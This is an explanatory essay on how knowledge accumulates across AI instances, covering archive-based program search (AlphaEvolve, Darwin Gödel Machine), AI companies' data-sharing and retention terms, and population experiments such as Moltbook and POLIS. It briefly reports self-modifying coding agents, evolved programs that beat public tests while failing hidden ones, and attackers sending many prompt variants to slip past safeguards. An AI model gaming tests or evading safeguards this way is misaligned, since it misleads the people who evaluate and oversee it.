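Suppose the solutions are programs that compress files, and the score is the percentage of space saved. The grid has four cells, one for each combination of program length (short or long) and memory use (low or high). It starts with program A, which is short, uses little memory and saves 40%, and program B, which is long, uses a lot of memory and saves 60%.

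| Program picked | New program | Kind | Space saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Long, little memory | 35% | Stored, because the cell was empty |
| B | D | Long, much memory | 55% | Discarded, because B is better |
| C | E | Long, much memory | 70% | Replaces B |

A search that kept only the best program would have discarded C and kept altering B. C was the worst program in the grid, but it was a stepping stone to the best one. Stepping stones matter when every small change to the current best solution makes it worse, because the search can then reach a better solution only by going through ones with lower scores.

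Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, so solutions of one kind helped the search for others. But if steady small improvements would have led to the best solution anyway, the effort spent on other cells is wasted. The user also has to guess which features will matter.

### Past opponents in AlphaStar's league

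In a competitive game, a player's score depends on its opponents. Suppose each new version of a rock, paper, scissors player trains only against the latest one. If that version always plays rock, the next learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Training can continue this way forever without progress. Against a league with equal numbers of all three, no move has an advantage over the others, so a player has no reason to keep switching.

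In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league where current players played against frozen copies of past ones. They more often faced the copies they tended to lose to. The league also included exploiters, players trained to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank for human players. The stored players served mainly as opponents, to keep new players able to beat old strategies.

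### Language models that build on stored programs

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to change programs, because most random changes break them. The system stored short Python functions with their scores, showed the model some of the good ones and asked for a better one. It found, for example, a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, more than mathematicians had managed before.

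FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model and could change only 10 to 20 lines of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. For each attempt, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program and several others from its database and shows them to a Gemini model with their scores. The model proposes changes, an evaluation program written by the user scores the result, and promising programs go into the database. The database chooses parents by combining ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", groups of programs that evolve mostly apart.

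AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. The search program that found this method resulted from 15 successive changes. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

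The Gemini models' weights didn't change during these searches. An instance given the product of fourteen earlier changes could add a fifteenth without having seen the earlier sessions. The evaluation program also removes the need to decide whose account to trust, just as a test that counts the records would for the library fault.

Other groups have since built similar systems, including OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve to find matrices of zeros and ones that contain many ones but avoid certain patterns. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a run in which OpenEvolve stored only about 12% of the programs its model wrote. AlphaEvolve is now a cloud service, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

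*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the agents themselves. Its archive stores coding agents, meaning the tools and instructions around a frozen language model.

1. The system picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. Another model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a child.
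4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the chance of being picked is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker but less explored agent.

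In 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. It had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a task and picked the best. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents. These improvements are code, so they can work with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one 59.5%. But an agent that evolved on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, gained only about one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues switched its model.

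The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own procedure for proposing improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in several fields.

### Searches without an archive

Zhang and colleagues tested what the archive contributed by removing parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
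| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the agents hardly improved, but that version also lacked selection, because it kept the latest working agent even if it was worse than the one before. A version that always built on the best agent achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain, so keeping weaker agents as possible parents added about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot.

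Eight points on Polyglot is only four of the 50 test tasks. Three runs of the full system gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the other versions. The best agent scored 30.7% on the whole of Polyglot, compared with 38.0% on the 50 test tasks. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version without an archive.

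Novikov and colleagues ran a similar test by giving the model the same initial program every time. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse than AlphaEvolve at finding matrix multiplication methods and at the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found much smaller benefits. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with an archive, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. The first simple method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. The second showed the model randomly chosen working programs from the previous batch, regardless of their scores.

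Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and building on earlier batches did so on six. Comparing these two simple methods gives a fairly direct measure of the effect of accumulation, because they differ mainly in whether the model sees earlier programs. Seeing earlier programs improved the result on four problems, worsened it on two and made no difference on three. It also improved the result in seven of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit.

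These comparisons are rough because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. Still, other results also suggest that the details of the archive often matter little. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared searches that kept written hypotheses and plans with searches that didn't, and each version's best program scored between 0.857 and 0.877. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results more favourable to elaborate archives. A plain evolutionary search needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full system at packing 26 circles into a square.

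Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, help explain why an archive may add so little. They examined 121 runs of four systems, with 100 rounds in each run. The typical winning program was only six changes away from the starting program in mathematics, and four in competitive programming. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

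Much of the progress late in the mathematics runs also came from tuning the programs' numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned them with a standard optimiser, using 24 trials for each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

If a good solution is only a few changes away, many independent attempts may find it as easily as a search that uses an archive. An archive should help more when a solution takes a long series of changes, such as the 15 that led to AlphaEvolve's matrix result. The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions may be another example. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and each simple method reached 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so the archive may not explain the difference.

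### A comparison with cumulative culture

These systems have the basic ingredients of cumulative culture, because they keep past results, vary them and select among them. They are better than people at keeping results. In Henrich's model, a small group can lose a craft when nobody copies the best maker well enough. In an archive, a failed change leaves the original program intact, so even a single searcher can't lose its best result.

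Variation is weaker because the searchers are often copies of one model, which tend to have similar ideas. They restored 30% of lines, which suggests that they often return to ideas they have already tried.

Selection usually depends on one fixed score. These systems can't change that score, whereas people can notice that it is misleading or that a different question would be more useful. Pelleriti and colleagues checked competitive programming runs against hidden tests. For at least 30% of problems, two of the four systems produced programs that did better on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones. Reformulating a problem can also improve results more than searching harder. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one mathematical problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Every method then improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, whereas AlphaEvolve had only improved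 it from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

Archives also involve little teaching, since they usually show the next instance which programs worked but not why earlier ones failed. GEPA, one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, does write lessons in words, but its models restored deleted lines about as often as those in the other three. Agents also normally get no credit for helping their successors, unlike the people who passed on video game advice. The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer because it guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

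People currently do most of the teaching, by putting hints in the instructions. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing problem with an expert's advice about where to place large and small circles, and it reached its best known result every time. Without the advice, it did so in only one of three runs.

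## Privacy, contracts and data isolation between customers

An archive, a memory store or a retrained model can use only the sessions that its owner is allowed to use. The leading AI companies sell the same models to thousands of organisations, some of which compete with one another, and the companies' standard business terms keep each customer's sessions separate. Much of what instances learn while working for a customer would therefore stay with that customer, even if engineers solved every technical problem of sharing it.

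### Which sessions can become training data

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat individuals differently from organisations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations in ChatGPT and tasks in its coding agent Codex unless the user opts out. Unless the customer opts in, it doesn't train on sessions from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies' programs use to call the model.

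In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, Anthropic asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. To keep using Claude, existing users had to decide by 8 October. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to anyone using the API.

Google and Mistral had similar terms in 2025. Google could use chats from its consumer Gemini app, depending on the user's settings, but needed permission to use its business customers' Workspace data. It also offered a free version of its API on condition that it could use the prompts to improve its products, but it didn't use paying customers' prompts this way. Mistral trained on chats from individual plans unless the user opted out, and excluded team and enterprise plans by default.

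The opt-outs have exceptions. If an opted-out ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, reads Anthropic's January 2026 privacy policy as allowing training on feedback and on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Opting out keeps new conversations out of future training but doesn't remove old ones from a model already trained on them.

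Suppose the agent that found the library fault was running through Anthropic's API. Anthropic couldn't train on the session without its customer's permission. If a freelancer had done the same job from a Max account with training switched on, Anthropic could keep the session for five years and train on it, even though the billing program belongs to the freelancer's client.

These exclusions matter most for rare discoveries. If a developer may use one session in ten, and 22 agents independently fix the same fault, there is a 90% chance that at least one of those fixes is in a usable session. If only one agent fixes it, the chance is 10%. The usable sessions also come mainly from individuals, so they probably include little of the long, difficult work done inside large companies.

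### Why companies keep their sessions private

A coding agent's context may contain details of a company's unreleased products, its security weaknesses and its clients' confidential material. American and European law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets a supplier reuse its code could weaken its claim to that protection.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one. A bank that collects account details to answer a customer's question can't assume it may also pass them on to train a coding model. An AI company that serves a business usually acts as a processor, meaning it handles personal data on the business's instructions. If it trained its own model on that data, it would be using the data for its own purpose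 and would need a legal basis.

The GDPR also lets people demand the erasure of their data in many circumstances. Data is easy to delete from a memory store but hard to remove from a model's weights. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training, which is much easier than removing them from a model that has already trained on them.

Companies also worry that a model will repeat one customer's material to another. In the federated experiment with Enron emails, the shared model completed up to 1.6% of the emails almost word for word. At that rate, a company that contributed 100,000 emails would have 1,600 at risk. However, the model had to be prompted with most of each email, which another customer would hardly ever type by chance. Pooling data from thousands of companies instead of four would reduce each one's influence, but a much larger model would probably memorise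 more. The risk in a commercial product could therefore be higher or lower.

A model can also leak a customer's information without quoting it. If it learned from a drug company's sessions that a certain protein was a promising target, it might recommend that protein to a competitor. A test for copied text would miss this.

The lesson about the library poses none of these risks, because the library is open source and the workaround reveals nothing about the customer. But the terms cover the whole session, including the lesson. By default, OpenAI does not train on "any inputs or outputs" from its business products, whether they contain a trade secret or a bug report about somebody else's software.

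### Storage, access, training and memory

An AI company that "uses" a customer's data may store a session, let its staff read it, train a model on it, or put lessons from it into a memory that other instances can search. Permission for one of these uses doesn't imply permission for the others.

A company can store a session for 30 days to look for hackers without training on it. It can also analyse a session automatically without letting any employee read it. A promise not to train doesn't necessarily rule out a memory store shared between customers, because adding an entry to a database changes no weights. Confidentiality clauses would normally prevent that sharing. OpenAI treats memory and training separately in its description of Temporary Chat, a mode that doesn't create memories or contribute to training.

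How long a company stores sessions also limits what it could later learn from them. Anthropic keeps individuals' sessions for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't. With a new model every three months, a 30-day limit would leave at most a third of one cycle's sessions available at any time, even if every customer then agreed to share them.

### Anthropic's retention rule

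Many regulated companies had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days of storage from 9 June on every platform, including for organisations that already had such an agreement. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through.

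The rule changed storage and access but not training. Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and a log recorded every access. Even so, some customers feared that their material would end up in a model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes companies that demanded assurances or limited which models their employees could use and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they don't train on enterprise customers' data by default. They do collect metadata about how these customers use their products, but exactly what that includes is unclear.

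The GDPR doesn't forbid a supplier to hold personal data for 30 days, but it requires a lawful purpose, a suitable contract and adequate protection. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore goes too far in claiming that storing such data violates the law. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have professional rules about who may see their files. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports as examples.

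That announcement, on 1 September, introduced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which a business stores its sessions in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the sessions for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers until the system was ready. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the public beta opened in November.

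| Arrangement for businesses | Where the sessions are | Which Anthropic staff may read them | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Discarded after automatic checks | None | Only with permission |
| June 2026 rule | With Anthropic or a cloud provider for 30 days | A few approved reviewers, mainly if flagged | Only with permission |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | None | No |

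The compromise makes pooling harder in practice. Anthropic keeps no copy once the data reaches the customer's storage, so it has no logs of its own to train on if the customer later changes its mind. But the customer has a complete record of what its agents did, which it could use to build its own memory store or train its own adapter.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Anthropic announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA, that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours.

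The agents examined reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and picked out a family of these enzymes found in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The genes for this family lie beside a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

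Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzyme system that Claude was said to have discovered. His team had studied it for four years without publishing, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, which relays an interview with The New York Times. For the past three years, the team had regularly used Anthropic's models in its research and had given them important findings. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly relied on the team's work, and he worried that the team's information might be used to train future versions.

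Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' inputs, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records.

The published evidence tends to support an independent discovery. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats. They trace this to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, so Claude could plausibly have made the finding without any help from Copenhagen. But transcripts don't record everything in training that made an agent likely to act as it did. Yoon and colleagues also chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, so people had narrowed the search before the agents began.

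Anthropic's denial is broader than one would expect from its consumer terms, which have allowed training on some users' chats since 2025. Anthropic may have meant only the model that made the discovery, or it may have had permission to train on the chats and not used it. Whether it could have trained on the Copenhagen chats depends on the team's account type and settings.

Anthropic could test this more directly by comparing the probability the model assigns to the team's unpublished details with the probability it assigns to altered versions. Researchers use such comparisons to detect memorised phrases. A much higher probability for the true details would be suspicious, but a capable model might infer some of them from published biology, so the comparison would have to use details that nobody could easily infer, such as the team's private names for things.

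Mestre has decided to stop using Claude, according to Newsroom America. So people who suspect a leak may share less with a model even if nothing leaked, and researchers with unpublished results have the most to lose.

### Sharing less than the whole session

A developer can ask selected customers to opt in to sharing their data. OpenAI lets API customers share data, for example through feedback, and has a separate Codex setting that allows training on a user's full coding environment. A company could agree for a project built entirely on open-source code and refuse for its billing program. Someone would then have to sort the projects, and a password saved in the wrong folder could be shared with the developer.

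Sharing statistics can reveal less than sharing individual conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff see topics and totals instead of individual chats. Clio drops groups with too few users. Google's keyboard applies a similar threshold when it counts new words, and adds differential privacy.

Such totals can help the developer decide where to look for a diagnosis, though they can't pass one on. If agents at 40 companies each spent more than half an hour on the same library, the developer could have its own agent investigate the library without using any customer's code. That would take another forty minutes, but only once, and the developer would own the result and could publish it or train on it. This wouldn't work for a fault that only appears in one customer's private data.

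Anthropic's new automated safeguards produce warnings that contain neither prompts nor responses, Pogorelec reports. A similar program could scan logs in a customer's own cloud for lessons instead of attacks, write up the lessons without the customer's details, and let an employee approve each one before it leaves. The private and public tiers of the cq memory store follow the same idea. A reviewer would still have to recognise a trade secret phrased as general advice, and approving thousands of notes would take a lot of time.

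The simplest solution is to share only within one organisation. In *Claude Enterprise*, Anthropic promises to connect Claude to a company's internal knowledge while keeping the data under the company's control. A private memory store or an adapter trained on a company's own sessions also avoids sharing with other customers, although the company still has to keep one department's salary data from appearing in answers to another department.

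Private stores can recover much of the lost time. Suppose the three thousand agents that meet the library fault work for 300 companies, ten at each. Without sharing, they spend a total of 2,000 hours finding it. If one agent in each company finds it and tells the other nine in time, the total falls to 200 hours. A store that every company could read would cut it to forty minutes, but private stores already save 90% of the time. They help less when each company has fewer agents, and a company's only agent has no colleagues to learn from.

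### Paying or pressing customers to share

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects developers to want much more than this. They will subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, Patel predicts, especially on difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away its search engine. They may also keep their best models from customers who refuse. The incentive would be strong because a better model attracts more work, which gives it more to learn from. Patel points out that Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it. If models learned mainly from deployment, such a delay would lose four months of lessons to competitors.

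Google's free API was already a small subsidy of this kind. Anthropic's June rule resembled the threat because companies that insisted on zero retention couldn't use the newest models, although the rule's purpose was safety. The rule lasted only twelve weeks for eligible businesses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers using these models. Large customers forced Anthropic to retreat over storing their data for 30 days, so they would probably resist compulsory training on it even harder. Individuals and small companies have less bargaining power.

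Anthropic has also promised never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission. The promise would still allow it to charge less to customers who give that permission.

The developer might have to pay companies a considerable price to contribute their sessions, because a contributor bears all the harm from any leak while most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Once the lessons are in the shared weights, even companies that contributed nothing get them. The developer could reserve the improved model for contributors, but then it would have to maintain and test two versions, and would lose sales of the better one.

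Patel also distinguishes between updating one customer's copy of the weights and merging such updates into the main model. A customer could accept the first and refuse the second, and its agents would still get better at its own work. This makes pooling harder to sell, because customers can get what they most want from continual learning without sharing. But private weights are efficient only for organisations with a lot of traffic, so smaller customers may have more reason to accept a discount and join the pool. Some will hesitate because, as Patel also notes, once a model has spent months learning how a company works, switching to a competitor means starting again, which lets the developer raise its prices.

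## Whether weak continual learning makes AI populations culturally weaker than their numbers

If most lessons stay with one customer or disappear at the end of a session, running more instances gets more work done without adding much to what the instances know in common, so a huge AI population could still have a small culture. A million copies of a model can work on a million problems at once, but if none of them can keep what it learns or pass it on, the next million will start from the same point as the first million.

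Keeping a lesson and sharing it are separate abilities. An instance that forgets everything can still leave a note that thousands of others read. If one copy could learn continually in its own weights, it would keep its lessons, but the other copies would still need a way to get them.

### A model of partial sharing

Suppose there are 10,000 useful tricks, such as the workaround for the library fault, and each session finds one of them at random. Instances share a fraction s of their finds with everyone. After N sessions, the expected number of tricks in the common stock is about

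10,000 × (1 − e^(−sN / 10,000))

With 100,000 sessions, this gives:

| Finds shared | Reports reaching the common stock | Different tricks in it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | nearly 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,320 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Cutting sharing from 100% to 10% loses only about a third of the tricks, because ten sessions find each trick on average and most of the lost reports are repeats. Cutting it further to 1% loses 85% of the remaining tricks, because few of the remaining reports are repeats.

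Rare finds have no such protection. If each session has a chance p of making a particular find, the chance that the find reaches the common stock is about 1 − e^(−psN). In 100,000 sessions, a trick that one session in a hundred finds will have about 1,000 finders. At 1% sharing, about ten of them will report it, so it is almost certain to reach the common stock. A find with a one-in-a-million chance per session has a 9.5% chance of turning up at least once in those sessions, but only a 0.1% chance of being both found and shared at the same sharing rate.

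In both formulas, s and N appear only as a product. A million sessions that share 1% of their finds therefore add as much to the common stock as 10,000 sessions that share everything. In this precise sense, the larger population is culturally a hundred times weaker than its numbers.

Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that every find is correct and that any instance can locate and use it. It also treats finds as independent, although copies of one AI system tend to have similar ideas, so even a large number of copies may never try some things. And it assumes that more sharing is always better, which may be wrong if sharing makes the instances think alike.

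Its biggest omission is that many discoveries build on earlier ones. Suppose a discovery takes three steps and each session has time for only one. An agent that knows the earlier steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next one in a session. If agents share everything immediately, the discovery takes 3,000 sessions on average. If they share 1%, it takes 300,000. If they share nothing, it never happens, because every session starts again at the first step.

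### Two million agents that rarely reply

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened in January 2026 and soon had over two million members. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised their own agents as ordinary members and had them post problems with known answers.

They posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. No agent commented on 98.4% of them. A correct answer appeared under only 0.19%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% correctly on its own. The site did worse than Sonnet even on the 35 questions that attracted comments (11.4% compared with 20.0%).

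An easier test by Li and colleagues suggests why. They posted 103 school mathematics problems and put some of the necessary facts in separate comments, so that a reader had to combine them. The site's other agents didn't reply to 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 answers they gave were right. The agents could use one another's information when they engaged with it, but they seldom did. Across the site, discussions rarely went beyond a single round of replies.

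*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) also argues that the pattern of connections between agents matters more than their number. It cites a study of human groups by Woolley and colleagues, in which a group's collective intelligence was related to how equally its members took turns but had almost no relation to their average IQ.

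Nobody had given the Moltbook agents a reason to answer, so these results are weak evidence about a store that a company builds for its own agents. But Moltbook is a real example of a very large population whose members exchanged very little, and collectively they knew less than one of them could have worked out alone.

### Generations of small agents

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a series of short-lived agents can accumulate more knowledge than one long-lived agent with the same total experience. The agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent had to guess a hidden sequence of digits. In another, it moved around a grid of 49 squares, seeing only the nine in front of it, and had to visit goals in an order it had not been told.

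Each new agent could see the best member of the previous generation doing the task, but less and less often, until the new agent had to act alone. It got no extra reward for imitation, so it could learn for itself how much to copy.

The researchers tried this in two versions. In one, the weights were frozen and agents kept what they learned only in their internal state. In the other, agents learned by training, and every generation started from new random weights. On both tasks, both versions beat a single agent with the same total experience. In the training version of the digit task, agents that had gone through one round of learning from a predecessor beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations.

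Cook and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, a network's tendency to settle too early on what it learned first. A new agent avoids the old habits and can still copy the results. Resetting the last layers of a single agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best.

While the frozen-weight agents were first learning how to learn from others, they watched a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. When the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on it too much and explored too little, so later generations improved less.

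The experiment used tiny agents on toy tasks, and the researchers chose which member of each generation the next would watch. It shows that passing on behaviour can beat training for longer, but it doesn't test whether larger populations accumulate more. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (Cox, 2026) reports a similar ratchet in a population of very simple networks that selectively passed their current best estimates to one another. In earlier work with this method, the population succeeded in conditions where most isolated networks failed.

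### Four models that check one another

Language models can accumulate knowledge in a similar way. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built a system called POLIS from four different models, each with about 1 to 4 billion weights.

1. The system generates mathematics problems near the limit of what the models can do.
2. Each model proposes solutions on its own.
3. The others check every solution and reject it unless they all agree that it is right.
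4. The models rank the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
5. After 1,024 solutions have accumulated, every model trains an adapter on them.

The four models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points on average across four tests of mathematics and science. Zhuang then removed parts of the system. The table gives averages for all four models:

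| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 |
| Best method that trains each model alone | 50.4 |
| Full POLIS system | 54.8 |
| POLIS without shared memory | 49.6 |
| POLIS without weight updates | 45.5 |
| POLIS without peer checking | 37.8 |

When lessons spread unchecked, the models ended up worse than they had started, and worse than if no lessons had spread. The sharing model can't show this because all its finds are correct.

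Removing weight updates eliminated more than two-thirds of the gain, and removing the shared memory eliminated less. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the opposite for agents learning about a new environment, perhaps because mathematics depends more on practice.

Interaction itself accounts for only part of the headline improvement. Training each model alone, by the best of the methods Zhuang tried, achieved two-thirds of it, and working together added another 4.4 points. A mixed group improved faster and levelled off higher than groups of similar-sized models. A million copies of one model would lack even that variety, and the experiment did not test groups of more than four.

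### Notes in a simulated world

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest to testing accumulation in a population that can't change its weights. Twenty agents, all running the same 32-billion-weight model, began in a simulated world where food was scarce. They could move, send messages, take or give energy, reproduce, and leave texts on the ground for others to read and edit. No agent lived longer than 100 time steps, but a text could last indefinitely. Claude models later traced which texts had built on which others.

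In the standard version, populations survived for 1,671 steps on average and each agent wrote about five texts. The longest chain of texts, each derived from an earlier one, averaged 175 links. One chain grew from greetings and vague offers of help into a detailed plan for sharing energy.

In another version, agents could write texts but couldn't see the ones already there. These populations lasted longer, 2,251 steps on average, and produced a very large number of texts, but their chains stayed short and they accumulated little.

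Giving each agent a longer memory didn't help either. When agents could see their previous 20 steps instead of only the latest one, populations lasted 755 steps and agents wrote fewer texts. The paper attributes this to the longer history making each agent's decisions harder. A stronger model might handle a longer history better.

*TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative development doesn't follow from "scale, intelligence, or creativity alone". Its evidence about scale is indirect, because every run began with twenty agents and the experiment didn't compare small populations with large ones. It does show that a long-lived, productive population can fail to develop cumulatively. A long chain of texts also isn't the same as useful knowledge. Many of the texts were announcements and manifestos, and the populations that couldn't read them survived longer.

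### How people compare

People also share knowledge slowly and lose a lot of it. Someone who solves a problem at work may tell a few colleagues, and much of what experts know is lost when they retire or die. A child needs more than ten years of schooling to learn a small part of what earlier generations found out.

By contrast, copying a checkpoint loses nothing, and this is the strongest case for Hinton's argument about digital minds. Transformer suggests that AI models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, and none of it is lost when an instance ends.

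In Henrich's fishhook model, poor sharing can make a human group lose a craft. Suppose the typical learner's shortfall, α, is 12 times the spread, β. Skill then rises by 2.4β per generation if everyone can see a million makers, but falls by 2.2β if they can see only 10,000. Copying a checkpoint has no shortfall and no spread, so a skill in the weights can't decline because there are too few copies. It also can't improve until somebody trains a new version. Weak sharing therefore slows an AI population's progress without making it lose what it already had.

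Instances also leave behind work such as programs, proofs and published papers. Later instances can read this work, and developers can train on whatever is public. When the work produces knowledge, more copies clearly add to the knowledge that instances share. The claim of cultural weakness applies better to what an agent learns while working, such as which approaches failed and how a tool really behaves.

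But people keep what they learn, which is a great advantage. Suppose a person works 220 days a year for 40 years and each day finds one of the 10,000 tricks at random. Ignoring forgetting, that person ends up knowing about 5,850 of them. Instances that keep nothing find about as many in 8,800 one-day sessions, but no instance ever knows more than one. The person can combine the tricks and teach an apprentice the best ones.

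Agents with saved notes fall somewhere between the two. They can build on earlier sessions, but only if the notes record what mattered. The handoff experiments showed that notes often leave out observations that nobody has yet recognized as important.

### Is continual learning the bottleneck?

Dwarkesh Patel, who gave the saxophone example, still thinks AIs that rely on notes alone can't do whole jobs as competently as people. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he accepts that merging many separately updated copies into one model may be harder than updating a single copy, but he expects developers to manage it eventually.

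Patel also predicts that continual learning will make AI minds more diverse. He counts fewer than five prominent ones today, all quite similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Copies with different experience would become less alike, which would give a population more of the variation that cumulative culture depends on but also make the copies' weights harder to merge.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in 2025, according to Transformer. That August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Both remarks predate most of the experiments described here, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks now.

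Others doubt that weak continual learning matters much. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expected bigger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models would still transform society even if they lacked continual learning and stayed at roughly their current level. This is compatible with Patel's view, because a technology can transform society without doing whole jobs as well as people.

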